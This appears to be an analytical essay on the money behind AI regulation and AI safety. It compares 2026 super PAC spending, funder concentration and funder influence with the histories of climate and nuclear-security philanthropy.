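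Nisbet compared lobbying separately and found that the bill's opponents spent only somewhat more than its supporters. But he counted all lobbying by companies in the US Climate Action Partnership as support for the bill, even when it concerned taxes or defence contracts. Those companies included BP and ConocoPhillips, which were also funding the bill's opponents through the American Petroleum Institute. Brulle, who had reviewed the report, asked for his name to be removed from it.

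The two studies agree more than this dispute suggests, since they used different lists of organisations and both estimated the opponents' total income at roughly $900 million a year. If Nisbet's estimate of the climate share is roughly right, the groups Brulle studied spent perhaps $260 million a year on climate and energy. That is far less than the headlines implied, but more than all the foundation money that *Design to Win* found on the other side in 2007.

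Neither study measured what the money achieved. They show that both sides could afford a long national campaign, so a shortage of money is a poor explanation for the bill's failure. Skocpol's explanation, the lack of an organised public, is about how supporters spent their money. The opponents also had an easier task, since 41 senators could block the bill. Comparing budgets in a single year also leaves out whatever the think tanks had achieved in the previous twenty years.

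The economists Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode provided better evidence on outcomes in a 2019 study of lobbying on the bill. They used share prices to estimate what each company stood to gain or lose, and concluded that lobbying lowered the bill's chance of becoming law by 13 percentage points. Companies that expected to lose lobbied more effectively than those that expected to gain. The estimate depends heavily on their model, but it suggests that opposition money mattered without being decisive.

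### Leading the Future

Opponents of AI regulation organised much faster and went straight into elections. Their main group is Leading the Future, a super PAC, which is a political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give to candidates. It started in August 2025 with around $100 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose firm has invested in OpenAI, gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. By April 2026 the group and its affiliates said they had raised more than $140 million, according to *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (Axios, 2026).

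Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national law that would override state laws (federal pre-emption). It borrowed its method from Fairshake, a cryptocurrency industry super PAC. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the method as building a huge reserve, using it to punish candidates who favour regulation, and giving money to friendly candidates in both parties.

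Leading the Future works with both parties through two committees, Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans. Their advertising rarely needs to be about AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analysed more than 300 online campaigns. Among them, a Think Big advertisement in Utah praised a Democrat who "fought back against MAGA", while a separate advertisement promoted a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior".

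Meta has its own super PACs and concentrates on the states. According to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), these PACs aim to shape AI policy in Texas and California, and Meta and Google jointly back another committee that focuses on California's legislature. This focus makes sense because states have passed AI laws while Congress has not agreed on a national framework. Totals for House and Senate races therefore understate what the industry spent.

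### The money on the other side

Anthropic has given far more to support AI regulation than any large oil company gave to a rival of the Global Climate Coalition. Two former members of Congress founded Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) group, in late 2025 to counter Leading the Future. Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) says that both gifts are for public education and policy work and can't be used to influence the election of any candidate.

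The restriction may make little practical difference. Public First Action said in June that it had raised more than $80 million, only $20 million of it from Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). With that much other money, the group can spend Anthropic's on education and use the rest more freely. Foundations rely on similar reasoning when they give core support to a charity that also lobbies.

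Public First also has a super PAC for each party, Jobs and Democracy for Democrats and Defending Our Values for Republicans. Anthropic's Dario Amodei personally gave the network $1 million. Other groups favouring regulation draw on a wider set of donors. Guardrails Alliance, supported by technology workers and teachers' unions, raised $11.7 million. The cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen launched You Can Push Back. Individual researchers at OpenAI and Redwood Research also gave money, according to *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026).

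Curi put spending by safety groups and individual donors at $48 million by mid-October. After the election, Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, compared the super PACs using a tracker run by the publication Transformer, which counted $27.9 million from the industry's side and $44.4 million from groups favouring regulation, for a total of $72.3 million. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, which might suggest bias, but the tracker relies on official filings, and Newsweek's count of spending by pro-AI groups was similar, at just over $29 million. In a separate tracker, the writer Molly White counted $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Reports on AI money often use the much larger total given in White (2026), *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, but about $170 million of it came from cryptocurrency.

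By Gage's figures, supporters of regulation outspent the industry's committees by nearly 60 per cent, a lead close to the one Nisbet found for environmental groups in 2009. Neither comparison includes companies' own lobbying, so the same caution applies to both. The AI figures also omit much of what nonprofits spent without naming candidates. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counted more than $180 million in donations from AI companies, executives and investors to political groups on both sides, over twice the spending on federal races that either tracker found.

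Some of the money is hard to trace. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's findings, reports that Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and that a watchdog alleges this broke disclosure rules. Public First Action, as a 501(c)(4), can generally keep its donors' names private. In both cases the public can see much of the election spending but less about who funded it, as with DonorsTrust.

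### The fight over Alex Bores

The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June. Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, which requires AI companies to report safety incidents and publish information about their safeguards. A spokesperson for Leading the Future told Good Morning America that his policies would undermine American leadership in "AI innovation and job creation".

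Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Larsen's committee added nearly $2 million. Outside groups spent more than $40 million in total, making the race the most expensive House primary of the year, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). Bores finished second to Micah Lasher.

Leading the Future had made an example of Bores, a legislator who wrote an AI law, as it intended. But Lasher, who beat him, also campaigned on AI safety, so the seat did not go to an opponent of regulation. Nobody has shown that the advertisements caused the defeat, and Public First's much larger sum did not prevent it. Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

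### What the money bought in November

Leading the Future became cautious after the primaries. By 26 October it had spent only $7.4 million on general-election races, mostly in safe seats, although its network had $34 million in the bank. The table shows how the main competitive races went, using figures from Sataua and White.

| Race | Leading the Future and allies | Groups favouring regulation | Result |
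|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | – | Graham lost |
| Montana 1st, House | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | Guardrails opposed Flint | Flint lost |
| North Carolina 1st, House | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R), in her primary | $612,000 against Buckhout | Buckhout lost |
| Florida 25th, House | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D) | $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won |
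| Colorado 8th, House | – | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R); $977,000 for Manny Rutinel (D), in his primary | Rutinel won |
| Nebraska, Senate | – | $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts won |

The industry's side did badly, but so did Republicans, who lost more than 40 House seats to Democrats. Party explains most of these results at least as well as AI money does. The Democrats Public First backed won and the Republicans it backed mostly lost, with Ricketts the main exception. Guardrails Alliance and another group, Tomorrow Together, had 11 targets between them, and all were defeated. Senator Jon Husted of Ohio was on both lists, so the 11 targets were ten people, nine of them Republicans. The tenth, Jimmy Gomez of California, is a Democrat, so his defeat is harder to attribute to the national swing against Republicans.

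The evidence that voters disliked the industry is better. They opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, including many in Ohio. In South Carolina, the industry's support became a liability for Graham when her opponent called her "Data Center Darline". OpenAI's Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Win rates are a poor test of Leading the Future's strategy, because a committee that threatens legislators succeeds when one of them quietly drops a bill, and election results don't show that. Fairshake's influence in Congress also depended on fear, and White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, argues that its losses have weakened that influence. In AI, the threat seems to have prompted some of the opposition to Leading the Future. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund, told Curi that he began giving because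 he did not want a "deep-pocketed and ruthless political entity" to silence politicians. Leading the Future still has just over $20 million and says it is looking ahead to 2028.

### Different arguments and a divided industry

The Global Climate Coalition could dispute the science because most warnings came from scientists outside the industry. AI companies would find that awkward, because their own leaders have warned of catastrophe. According to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026), the donors behind Leading the Future mostly argue instead that strict rules would slow innovation and let China win. They add that companies can't work with a different law in every state. The Next Web (2026) reports that their campaign for pre-emption of state laws came after the Senate removed a pre-emption provision from a bill.

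Independent experts will find these arguments harder to answer than denial of global warming. Climate scientists could point to temperature records, but nobody has a comparable record of how much a testing requirement would slow American companies or how China would respond. Researchers can at least estimate what the tests would cost. The argument about China also appeals to both sides. When Anthropic (2026) announced its first gift, it called for controls on chip exports to keep the United States ahead, and opposed pre-emption unless Congress enacted stronger safeguards.

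Almost all the organised money from the fossil-fuel industry opposed binding limits, although the companies were never completely united. AI money is divided between companies and even within them. OpenAI's president funded one side, while some of its researchers funded the other. Advocates of AI regulation therefore have a rich ally that their climate counterparts lacked, but that ally has its own commercial interests. White told Michigan Public that the political fight "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". Opponents have also started to attack the safety funders themselves.

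The split between companies has not yet become a split between the parties, but the election moved in that direction. By late October, AI-sceptic groups had spent $9 million attacking Republicans and less than $1 million attacking Democrats (Rouhandeh, 2026, *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*). Guardrails' director told Curi that opposing the Trump administration on AI was "a very important place for Democrats to be stepping into". This may be good electoral advice, but Leading the Future rightly pointed out that an AI law will need 60 votes in the Senate, as cap and trade did, and most of the Republicans Public First tried to elect in 2026 lost.

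## How dependent is each field on a few funders?

Most grants for AI safety still come from one funder, although advocates of AI regulation raised money for the 2026 elections from companies, unions and individual researchers. If that funder ran out of money or lost interest, much of the field would have to find new support or shrink. This happened in nuclear security when the MacArthur Foundation left, and in AI safety on a smaller scale when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed.

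### Two measures of concentration

The simplest measure of funder concentration is the largest funder's share of a field's money. The Herfindahl index, which economists use to judge how far a few companies dominate a market, takes account of every funder. It squares each funder's share, written as a fraction, and adds up the squares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A field with a single funder has an index of 1, and a field with n equal funders has an index of 1/n. An index of 0.33 therefore means the field is about as concentrated as one with three equal funders.

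A field with a lower index can still be more vulnerable to losing its largest funder. Suppose one field has two funders that each provide half the money, and another has one funder that provides half and fifty that provide 1 per cent each. The first field has an index of 0.5 and the second about 0.26, but losing the largest funder could be worse in the second field because no other funder there is big enough to take over the grantees.

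The table uses the estimates that Manifund published on 1 November 2026, in millions of dollars. Longview Philanthropy mostly advises large donors, and Macroscopic is a Swiss nonprofit.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | 100 |
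| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 |
| Five smaller funders | 17 | 53 |
| **Total** | **566** | **1,852** |
| Largest funder's share | 72% | 54% |
| Herfindahl index | 0.54 | 0.33 |

On these figures, AI safety went from the equivalent of slightly fewer than two equal-sized funders to about three in a single year. But much of that change depends on guesses about two funders' giving. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, had not published a list of its AI safety grants by November, and Longview has taken its $200 million target off its website. If the OpenAI Foundation gave nothing and Longview gave the same as in 2025, Coefficient Giving's share would be 68 per cent and the index 0.48.

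The table has other weaknesses. It mixes money spent with money promised over several years, and promised money doesn't always arrive. The Navigation Fund, a foundation started by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but Manifund thinks the money never arrived. Coefficient Giving's $1 billion may include some money for biosecurity. The table also counts some money twice, because funders give to one another. BlueDot Impact, for example, has raised $71 million, at least a third of it from Coefficient Giving.

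Counting by source of wealth gives a higher figure than counting by fund. Coefficient Giving expects its $1 billion to come from Good Ventures, the foundation of Tuna and Moskovitz. Moskovitz is also paying $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round and pledged about $5 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons, a platform for joint grantmaking. These two contributions raise the couple's share to 55 or 56 per cent, depending on whether Coefficient Giving's total already includes them.

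### Nuclear security and climate

*The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Alexandra Toma, 2022) estimated that private funders gave about $47 million a year for nuclear issues, including about $15 million, or 32 per cent, from MacArthur. Toma ran an association of peace and security funders and had access to its grants database. Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding* puts MacArthur's grants nearer $20 million a year, which would make its share about 40 per cent.

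Toma didn't publish the other funders' totals, but her figures put the index between 0.10 and 0.31. MacArthur's share alone would make it 0.10 if all the other funders were tiny, and it would be 0.31 if two others gave as much as MacArthur and a fourth gave the rest. Carnegie Corporation was also one of the largest funders, so the true figure was probably somewhere in the middle. Nuclear security funding was therefore less concentrated than AI safety funding is now, though the field had much less money.

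Climate philanthropy was concentrated at first but became less so. When ClimateWorks handled about half of foundation giving, the concentration index by fund was at least 0.25. The index for that period is lower when counted by source of wealth, because ClimateWorks pooled several foundations' money. By 2019 ClimateWorks' share was about 5 per cent, which added only about 0.0025 to the index.

There seems to be no current ranked list of climate funders from which to calculate an index. A foundation would have had to provide more than $3 billion of the $6 billion that foundations gave to climate work in 2024 to match Coefficient Giving's expected share of AI safety funding. Inside Philanthropy's *MacArthur's Big Bets Are Winding Down* reports that MacArthur, a major climate funder, put only $458.7 million into its climate programme over less than a decade, or roughly $50 million a year. MacArthur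 planned to end that programme in 2026, but this should damage climate work far less than its exit damaged nuclear security.

### When MacArthur left

In February 2021 MacArthur emailed its nuclear grantees to say it was winding down its nuclear programme. John Tierney, who runs the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, told Inside Philanthropy that he hadn't expected it and doubted that anyone else in the field had. But MacArthur gave the grantees almost three years to prepare, supported them through the $30 million closing programme, and helped some look for other donors. It closed the nuclear programme in 2023.

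Toma estimated that the field would then be about $5 million a year short. This assumed that Longview would give about $10 million a year through a new nuclear programme. Longview had hired Carnegie's former nuclear programme officer to help lead it. Longview still runs a nuclear fund but doesn't publish its total, so it is hard to check whether it gave that much. Of the older funders, the Skoll Foundation said it had no plans to change its work. The Ploughshares Fund offered to support the field more broadly, but it had been receiving money from MacArthur.

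The $5 million gap understates what grantees lost. Much of MacArthur's money was multi-year core support, and Tierney's organisation did not have to reapply every year as long as its work was on track. A new donor giving the same amount in one-year project grants would not replace that support.

The damage also depended on how much each grantee relied on MacArthur. Tierney said his organisation was stable because MacArthur's money wasn't a big enough part of its budget for the exit to threaten it. Rachel Bronson of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* called the exit disruptive. Toma worried most about organisations with few other large donors, and predicted a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain". There seems to be no count of how many experts left.

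The other nuclear funders would have had to increase their giving by almost half to replace MacArthur completely, while the other AI safety funders would have had to multiply theirs by 3.6 to replace Coefficient Giving in 2025.

Toma also saw an advantage in the exit. She argued that a sole funder can keep a weak organisation on "life-support" for years without giving it enough to do its job, and that some groups should take the opportunity to merge or close. This is a fair point about weak groups, but when money suddenly runs short, groups with good fundraisers or an endowment are more likely to survive, whatever the quality of their work.

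### When FTX collapsed

AI safety lost a major funder much faster. In February 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, and several colleagues launched the FTX Future Fund to support work on humanity's long-term future, including AI safety and pandemic prevention. The fund planned to give at least $100 million in its first year, and by the end of June it had announced $132 million in grants and investments. It also gave many outsiders budgets to make grants themselves.

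In November that year, customers rushed to withdraw their money from FTX and discovered that it didn't have enough to repay them. The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November, a day before FTX filed for bankruptcy, and warned that the fund would probably not honour many of its grants. Some grantees had already hired people or left jobs because they had been promised grants. A court later sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for fraud.

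Grantees who had already received their money were also at risk, because the managers of a bankrupt company can try to recover payments it made before it failed. Effective Ventures, a group of charities in the effective altruism movement, agreed to return about $27 million. A grantee that had already spent its grant could end up with a debt as well as a gap in its budget.

Open Philanthropy invited applications from people who had lost grants. That helped them, but it also made the field more dependent on its largest funder.

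Few people saw FTX's collapse coming. Five months earlier, Toma was praising Bankman-Fried's grasp of how political money brings about change. Grantees could hardly have been expected to find a fraud that FTX's professional investors had missed, but they could have asked how long they would survive without the next payment and kept enough in reserve to wind down properly.

Regranting has become popular again. Young (2026), who evaluates grants for Lightcone Commons, writes in *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?* that the field may be back in a "freewheeling" period like 2022. Young is asking about poor grants and weak safeguards, not the fraud. Regranting spread the losses from FTX's failure to many individuals and new groups that had no other funder.

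### Fortunes that depend on AI companies

Both measures treat funders as independent. If two funders each have a 10 per cent chance of losing most of their money within two years, and the two risks are unrelated, the chance that both lose it is 1 per cent. If both hold their money in shares of the same company, the chance is close to 10 per cent. Because of this correlated risk, a field can have many funders and still lose most of its money at once. NTI had the simplest version of the problem when the value of Ted Turner's pledge fell with one company's share price.

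A growing part of the money available for AI safety comes from AI companies' shares. Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026 at a record valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). Fortune (2026) describes the pledge as 80 per cent of their wealth, which is nearly the same for people whose fortunes are mostly Anthropic shares. Either way, the dollar amount will rise and fall with the share price.

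Anthropic also plans to put 5 per cent of its shares, worth $75 billion at the listing price, into the Public Benefit Fund. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the board may add another 2 per cent each time the company's value rises by 50 per cent above a baseline. If the baseline were the listing price, a 50 per cent rise and the extra shares would take the fund from $75 billion to about $158 billion. Shareholders still have to approve the plan, and Anthropic will own the fund.

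The OpenAI Foundation holds 26 per cent of OpenAI, a stake worth about $130 billion, according to *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026). Manifund estimates the foundation's AI safety grants in 2026 at $250 million, about 0.2 per cent of the stake's value.

Nobody knows how much of this wealth will go to AI safety. Anthropic's example of a possible use for its fund is helping workers who lose out because of AI, and many of its employees are interested in global health or animal welfare. Stan reports that Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy of all kinds if both companies list their shares. Even a small part of that would transform AI safety, which is expected to receive less than $2 billion in 2026.

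Suppose Anthropic's founders gave away 5 per cent of their $112 billion each year through seven foundations of equal size, with a tenth of the money going to AI safety. Each foundation would then give the field $80 million a year. Adding these grants to Manifund's figures for 2026 would cut Coefficient Giving's share from 54 to 41 per cent and the concentration index from 0.33 to 0.20. The field would look much more diverse by the usual measures, but all seven new foundations would depend on Anthropic's share price.

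Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked a few people how likely the leading AI companies were to lose, say, 80 per cent of their value within two years. One had got an estimate of 10 per cent from Anthropic's Claude, but would have guessed higher. Chen, who founded Manifund, suspects that Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn also have a lot of their money in AI. This is hard to check because neither publishes a full list of investments. Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake to a nonprofit in 2025, according to a spokesperson Pollard cites, so they no longer stand to profit from it personally.

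A crash in AI shares might be less harmful than it sounds. The OpenAI Foundation would still own $26 billion of shares after an 80 per cent fall, about a hundred times what it is expected to give to AI safety in 2026. Turner's pledge was much more fragile because it took up most of his wealth. One of the people Chen consulted suggested that funding may be much less useful after a crash, since AI would probably be advancing more slowly. That is true if the technology has stalled, but Anthropic's shares could also collapse because a government shut the company down in favour of a rival, which would wipe out the money without removing the danger.

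Donors can reduce the risk by selling shares early and giving cash. Many Anthropic employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. Other donors offer some protection in the meantime. The Astralis Foundation, for example, pools money from more than a dozen donors and refuses gifts from major AI companies and their employees. But if a crash in AI shares brought down the wider stock market, as some Anthropic employees expect, it would hurt these donors too.

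### One large funder or several?

Coefficient Giving wants more large funders. It sometimes finds good projects that Good Ventures chooses not to support, including some conservative groups working on AI policy. Coefficient Giving also says that many organisations, especially in policy, need a wider range of donors to achieve their goals. Opponents can more easily dismiss a think tank with one big donor, even if its research is good.

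Having several funders also makes it less likely that one person's mistake will end a good project. If each of three funders wrongly rejected 30% of good projects, and their mistakes were unrelated, they would all turn down the same good project only 2.7% of the time (0.3³). The benefit is smaller if the funders hire from the same circles and share blind spots, which is likely in a field this young.

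New funders have to find staff, however. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that only 30 to 60 people worldwide work in AI safety grantmaking. If they handled all of the $1.85 billion expected in 2026, each would handle $31 million to $62 million on average. A new foundation may hire them away from an existing one. The head of Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme left for the OpenAI Foundation in July 2026. By November, Schmidt Sciences had not named a successor or announced any awards from two calls for proposals that closed in May, though the delay may have had other causes.

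Separate funders can also waste money by reviewing the same applications or paying for the same project twice. Lightcone Commons tries to prevent this by letting donors share evaluators and split the cost of each grant. Its first round attracted enough donors to give away about $45 million. But donors who rely on the same fifteen evaluators get fewer independent opinions than they would by evaluating applications separately.

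A more serious objection, which philosophers call the unilateralist's curse, is that a harmful project needs only one willing funder. In AI safety, such a project might accidentally make dangerous systems easier to build, or discredit the field with politicians. If each funder has a 5 per cent chance of misjudging the project and paying for it, the chance that at least one pays is 14 per cent with three independent funders and 54 per cent with fifteen.

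In these examples, a few large funders do better than one funder or many. Going from one funder to three prevents most of the wrongful rejections, while adding another dozen prevents few more and makes a harmful grant much more likely. The exact numbers are invented. A single funder that controls most of the money can also do more damage with one bad decision than any of fifteen smaller funders can.

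Funders can lower the risk by comparing their assessments before they make grants. In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund's organisers invited nine outside organisations to comment on 30 to 35 proposed grants that might do more harm than good. The organisations can't veto a grant, but a donor who decides to go ahead will have heard their objections.

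## Does the money shape what the experts say?

A field can come to agree with its main funder even if the funder never changes a word of anyone's report. Suppose 100 equally good researchers want to study nuclear weapons. Half sincerely think deterrence keeps the peace, and half sincerely doubt it. A foundation that believes in deterrence funds 60 per cent of the believers and 20 per cent of the doubters. It now supports 40 researchers, 30 of whom believe in deterrence.

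Besides choosing whom to fund, a funder can attach conditions to a grant, such as a change of topic. Grantees may also censor themselves because they want the next grant.

Conditions are the easiest of these influences to prove, because they are often recorded in letters or emails. Proving self-censorship requires comparing what experts publish with what they say in private, or checking whether they become bolder once their funding is secure. Selection is the hardest to prove, because much of the evidence concerns people who never got a grant. The best test would compare the views of successful and rejected applicants, but foundations rarely publish anything about the people they turn down.

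### The case against the big foundations

Books by the education scholar Edward Berman (1983) and the political scientist Inderjeet Parmar (2012) make the best-known case against the Ford, Carnegie and Rockefeller foundations. Berman and Parmar argued that the foundations built networks of scholars and institutions that shared the outlook of the American foreign policy establishment, and that these scholars' advice looked neutral because they worked outside government. McGeorge Bundy's career fits this account well. He went from Harvard to the White House to Ford, where he funded the training of arms control experts at Harvard.

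*Ford Foundation and Social Control* (Seybold, 1982) describes something similar in political science. Between 1951 and 1957, Ford gave more than $23 million to the behavioural sciences, more than any other institution did, including the federal government. It favoured surveys on practical questions, such as why people did not vote, over political theory. Ford supplied about 72 per cent of the Social Science Research Council's outside income between 1956 and 1969. At least 13 of the 23 presidents of the American Political Science Association from 1950 to 1973 belonged to the school Ford had backed.

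These figures show that Ford supported the winning side, but not that its money made that side win. Better polling methods and computers would have made survey research more popular anyway. Seybold also concedes that Ford could not prevent opposition to the ideas it supported.

Defenders of the foundations can reply that funded scholars often opposed official policy. Ford began funding a Cornell programme in 1973, a year after the programme's critical study of the American bombing of Indochina came out. Bundy approved of the grant, although he had helped to expand the Vietnam War. MacArthur's grantees included Daniel Ellsberg and physicists who organised a boycott of Reagan's missile defence programme.

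Critics answer that foundations tolerate dissent only within limits. Most of the scholars the foundations funded wanted governments to negotiate over nuclear weapons, a more conservative position than abolishing them. The critics may be right, but if they can dismiss every dissenter as one the foundations find acceptable, no evidence could count against their claim. To make it testable, they need to say in advance which views a foundation would refuse to fund.

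### Stability at low numbers

The MacArthur Foundation may have been reluctant to fund work on abolishing nuclear weapons. Judith Reppy of Cornell and Catherine Kelleher, another arms control scholar, ran a project on abolition, initially funded by Carnegie Corporation, that produced a course in Italy and a book. In 2015 they asked MacArthur for money to continue. By their account, the foundation's staff told them to change the subject from nuclear disarmament to "nuclear stability at low numbers".

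MacArthur did not tell the scholars what to conclude, but studying the new subject meant assuming that some weapons would remain. The staff may have thought abolition was unrealistic, and a foundation with a strategy has to turn down work that doesn't fit it. Still, the scholars would have had to give up the question they wanted to ask. Carnegie's earlier grant shows why it helps to have several funders.

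When MacArthur later paid for research that questioned deterrence, it put the new research network at Harvard's Managing the Atom project, which had mostly worked within established deterrence theory.

### Cornell turns down Koch money

Cornell's scholars also had to decide whose money to accept. Charles and David Koch, libertarian industrialists who distrusted American military interventions, set up foundations that spent about $25 million on university centres for international security between 2015 and 2019. The Kochs' representatives admired work by Sarah Kreps, a Cornell political scientist, on how the United States pays for its wars, and offered to support more of it. Kreps sat on the steering committee of the Reppy Institute (formerly the Peace Studies Program) and offered to use her contacts to seek a grant for the whole institute.

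Reppy firmly opposed taking money from the Charles Koch Foundation. She quoted the programme's founder, Franklin Long: "those who lie down with dogs wake up with fleas." Long had been willing to accept money from a fortune that had harmed society only after the donor had died, and both Kochs were still alive. The committee sided with Reppy. Some members worried about the foundation's reputation for attaching political conditions, and others had heard that its representatives took part in seminars at places it funded.

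Harvard and MIT accepted $3.7 million from Koch in 2017. Steven Miller, of Harvard's centre, argued that the money might go to less competent or less scrupulous scholars if Harvard refused it. That argument would justify taking almost anyone's money. But Cornell's refusal also had a drawback, because Koch was funding criticism of American wars and few other rich donors were. It is unclear whether Koch would have imposed conditions at Cornell.

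Some funding conditions are hard for readers to discover. An officer of the conservative Smith Richardson Foundation asked another Cornell political scientist not to acknowledge its support for his book on Russia's wars in Chechnya. As far as is known, he agreed to nothing that affected the book's argument, but readers could not judge whether the money had influenced it.

### Who pays the nuclear think tanks?

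Egeland and Pelopidas (2022), in *No such thing as a free donation?*, looked for all three kinds of influence in nuclear policy. They started with the top 40 foreign policy think tanks and the top 40 defence think tanks in a 2017 index, which came to 53 because the lists overlapped. They dropped seven that published too little about their donors and one that worked on corruption, then examined the finances of the other 45.

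Of the 45 think tanks in the sample, 58 per cent listed money from companies that help make or maintain nuclear weapons systems, 91 per cent from governments that rely on nuclear deterrence, and 56 per cent from both. The authors say every think tank took money from at least one of these sources, but their percentages imply that only about 42 did. The other three may be among the nine that were part of a government or formally linked to one.

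The definition of a vested interest is broad. It covers 39 countries, including every member of NATO, so a grant from Norway's foreign ministry counts even though Norway has no nuclear weapons. It was often unclear how large a donation was compared with a think tank's budget, or whether any of it reached the people who studied nuclear weapons. The Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, the top-ranked defence think tank, received between $1.6 million and $3.6 million from 11 companies with a vested interest in 2018.

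The interviews, conducted in 2020 and 2021, are more revealing. They covered nine current or former think tank analysts and four people who had managed grants, two for governments, one for an arms company and one for a foundation. All but one or two of the analysts admitted censoring themselves. Asked whether they had ever avoided a topic because donors or managers would dislike it, one answered, "all the time". The arms company's grant manager hoped that grants would make recipients think twice before contradicting the company's interests. A former foreign ministry official said recipients knew they might lose the next grant if they were "very disloyal".

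Direct censorship was rarer. One researcher resigned after a director cancelled a project, reportedly under pressure from its main funder. Another said a think tank had closed because a government withdrew its funding over critical work on deterrence.

Egeland and Pelopidas conclude that selection matters more than either kind of censorship. Funders seldom change an analyst's opinion, but they help decide which analysts have jobs. This is plausible, though the study has less evidence for it than for self-censorship, because it did not compare funded analysts with people who had failed to get funding. Egeland and Pelopidas also chose some interviewees on other interviewees' recommendations and did not seek a representative group, so the accounts of nine people can show that self-censorship exists but not how common it is.

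Egeland and Pelopidas also have a stake in the question because their research programme refuses money from such interests, as they mention in a summary for general readers. This is unusual in the field, and it may make them readier than most to suspect others.

The study says little about foundations that want fewer nuclear weapons, leaving them for later research and describing their money as tiny by comparison. It predicted that MacArthur's exit would give arms companies and governments more influence, so even a foundation that narrows debate in one direction may widen it overall.

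The interviewees disagreed about whether having many donors helps. One thought it made analysts freer, but another said that analysts with several donors water down their arguments until nobody objects. An analyst whose main funder could not easily withdraw its money found that reassuring, which is a point in favour of endowments like the one Ford gave Harvard.

### The Horizon fellows

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the Horizon Institute's fellows, some of whom were working on AI policy in Congress and federal agencies. Critics feared the fellows would turn lawmakers' attention from present harms, such as discrimination, to speculative catastrophes. They also pointed to Open Philanthropy's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, which might benefit from rules that smaller competitors could not afford to follow.

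Horizon replied that it did not promote policy positions and that the host offices directed the fellows' work. This is a good answer to the charge that a funder gave the fellows orders, and nobody seems to have produced evidence that one did, but it does not address selection. People who think AI catastrophe is a fantasy may be less likely to apply to Horizon, and an office that gets a free expert on AI has less reason to look for one with different views.

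Horizon could test this by surveying applicants' views on AI risk and publishing the results for applicants and fellows. Even if the fellows turned out to be more worried than other experts, Congress might still be better informed with them, because a short-staffed office without a fellow would probably rely more on company lobbyists.

### Counting the "doomers"

In November 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, made the much broader accusation that public distrust of AI was manufactured, according to Fortune (2025). He cited the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies media coverage of technology. She had documented hundreds of groups that wanted strict regulation or a moratorium, and traced much of their money to a few donors linked to effective altruism, including Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn, the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried. She put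 the total at more than $1 billion.

In October 2026 Weiss-Blatt published a new map of the funding, with a total of nearly $3 billion. That figure combines money donors have already given with money they are expected to give. Money not yet given cannot explain what the public thought in 2025, and in a field growing this fast it can be a large share of the total. By Manifund's estimates, for example, the amount expected for 2026 made up more than three-quarters of all AI safety funding for 2025 and 2026 combined.

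Weiss-Blatt's basic point about concentration is correct, and Coefficient Giving agrees. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that in October 2025 Coefficient Giving acknowledged that it held "a concentrated share" of AI safety funding and asked other donors to "correct our blind spots".

Sacks's conclusion does not follow from this. A map of grants shows who paid for a message, but not whether the message changed anyone's mind. Showing that would require evidence that distrust rose after funded campaigns, or was higher where they reached more people. Americans also have reasons to distrust AI that safety funders did little to promote, such as fears about jobs and objections to data centres near their homes. The groups on such a map do not all want the same thing either, and Coefficient Giving and PauseAI, for example, have been at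 odds for years.

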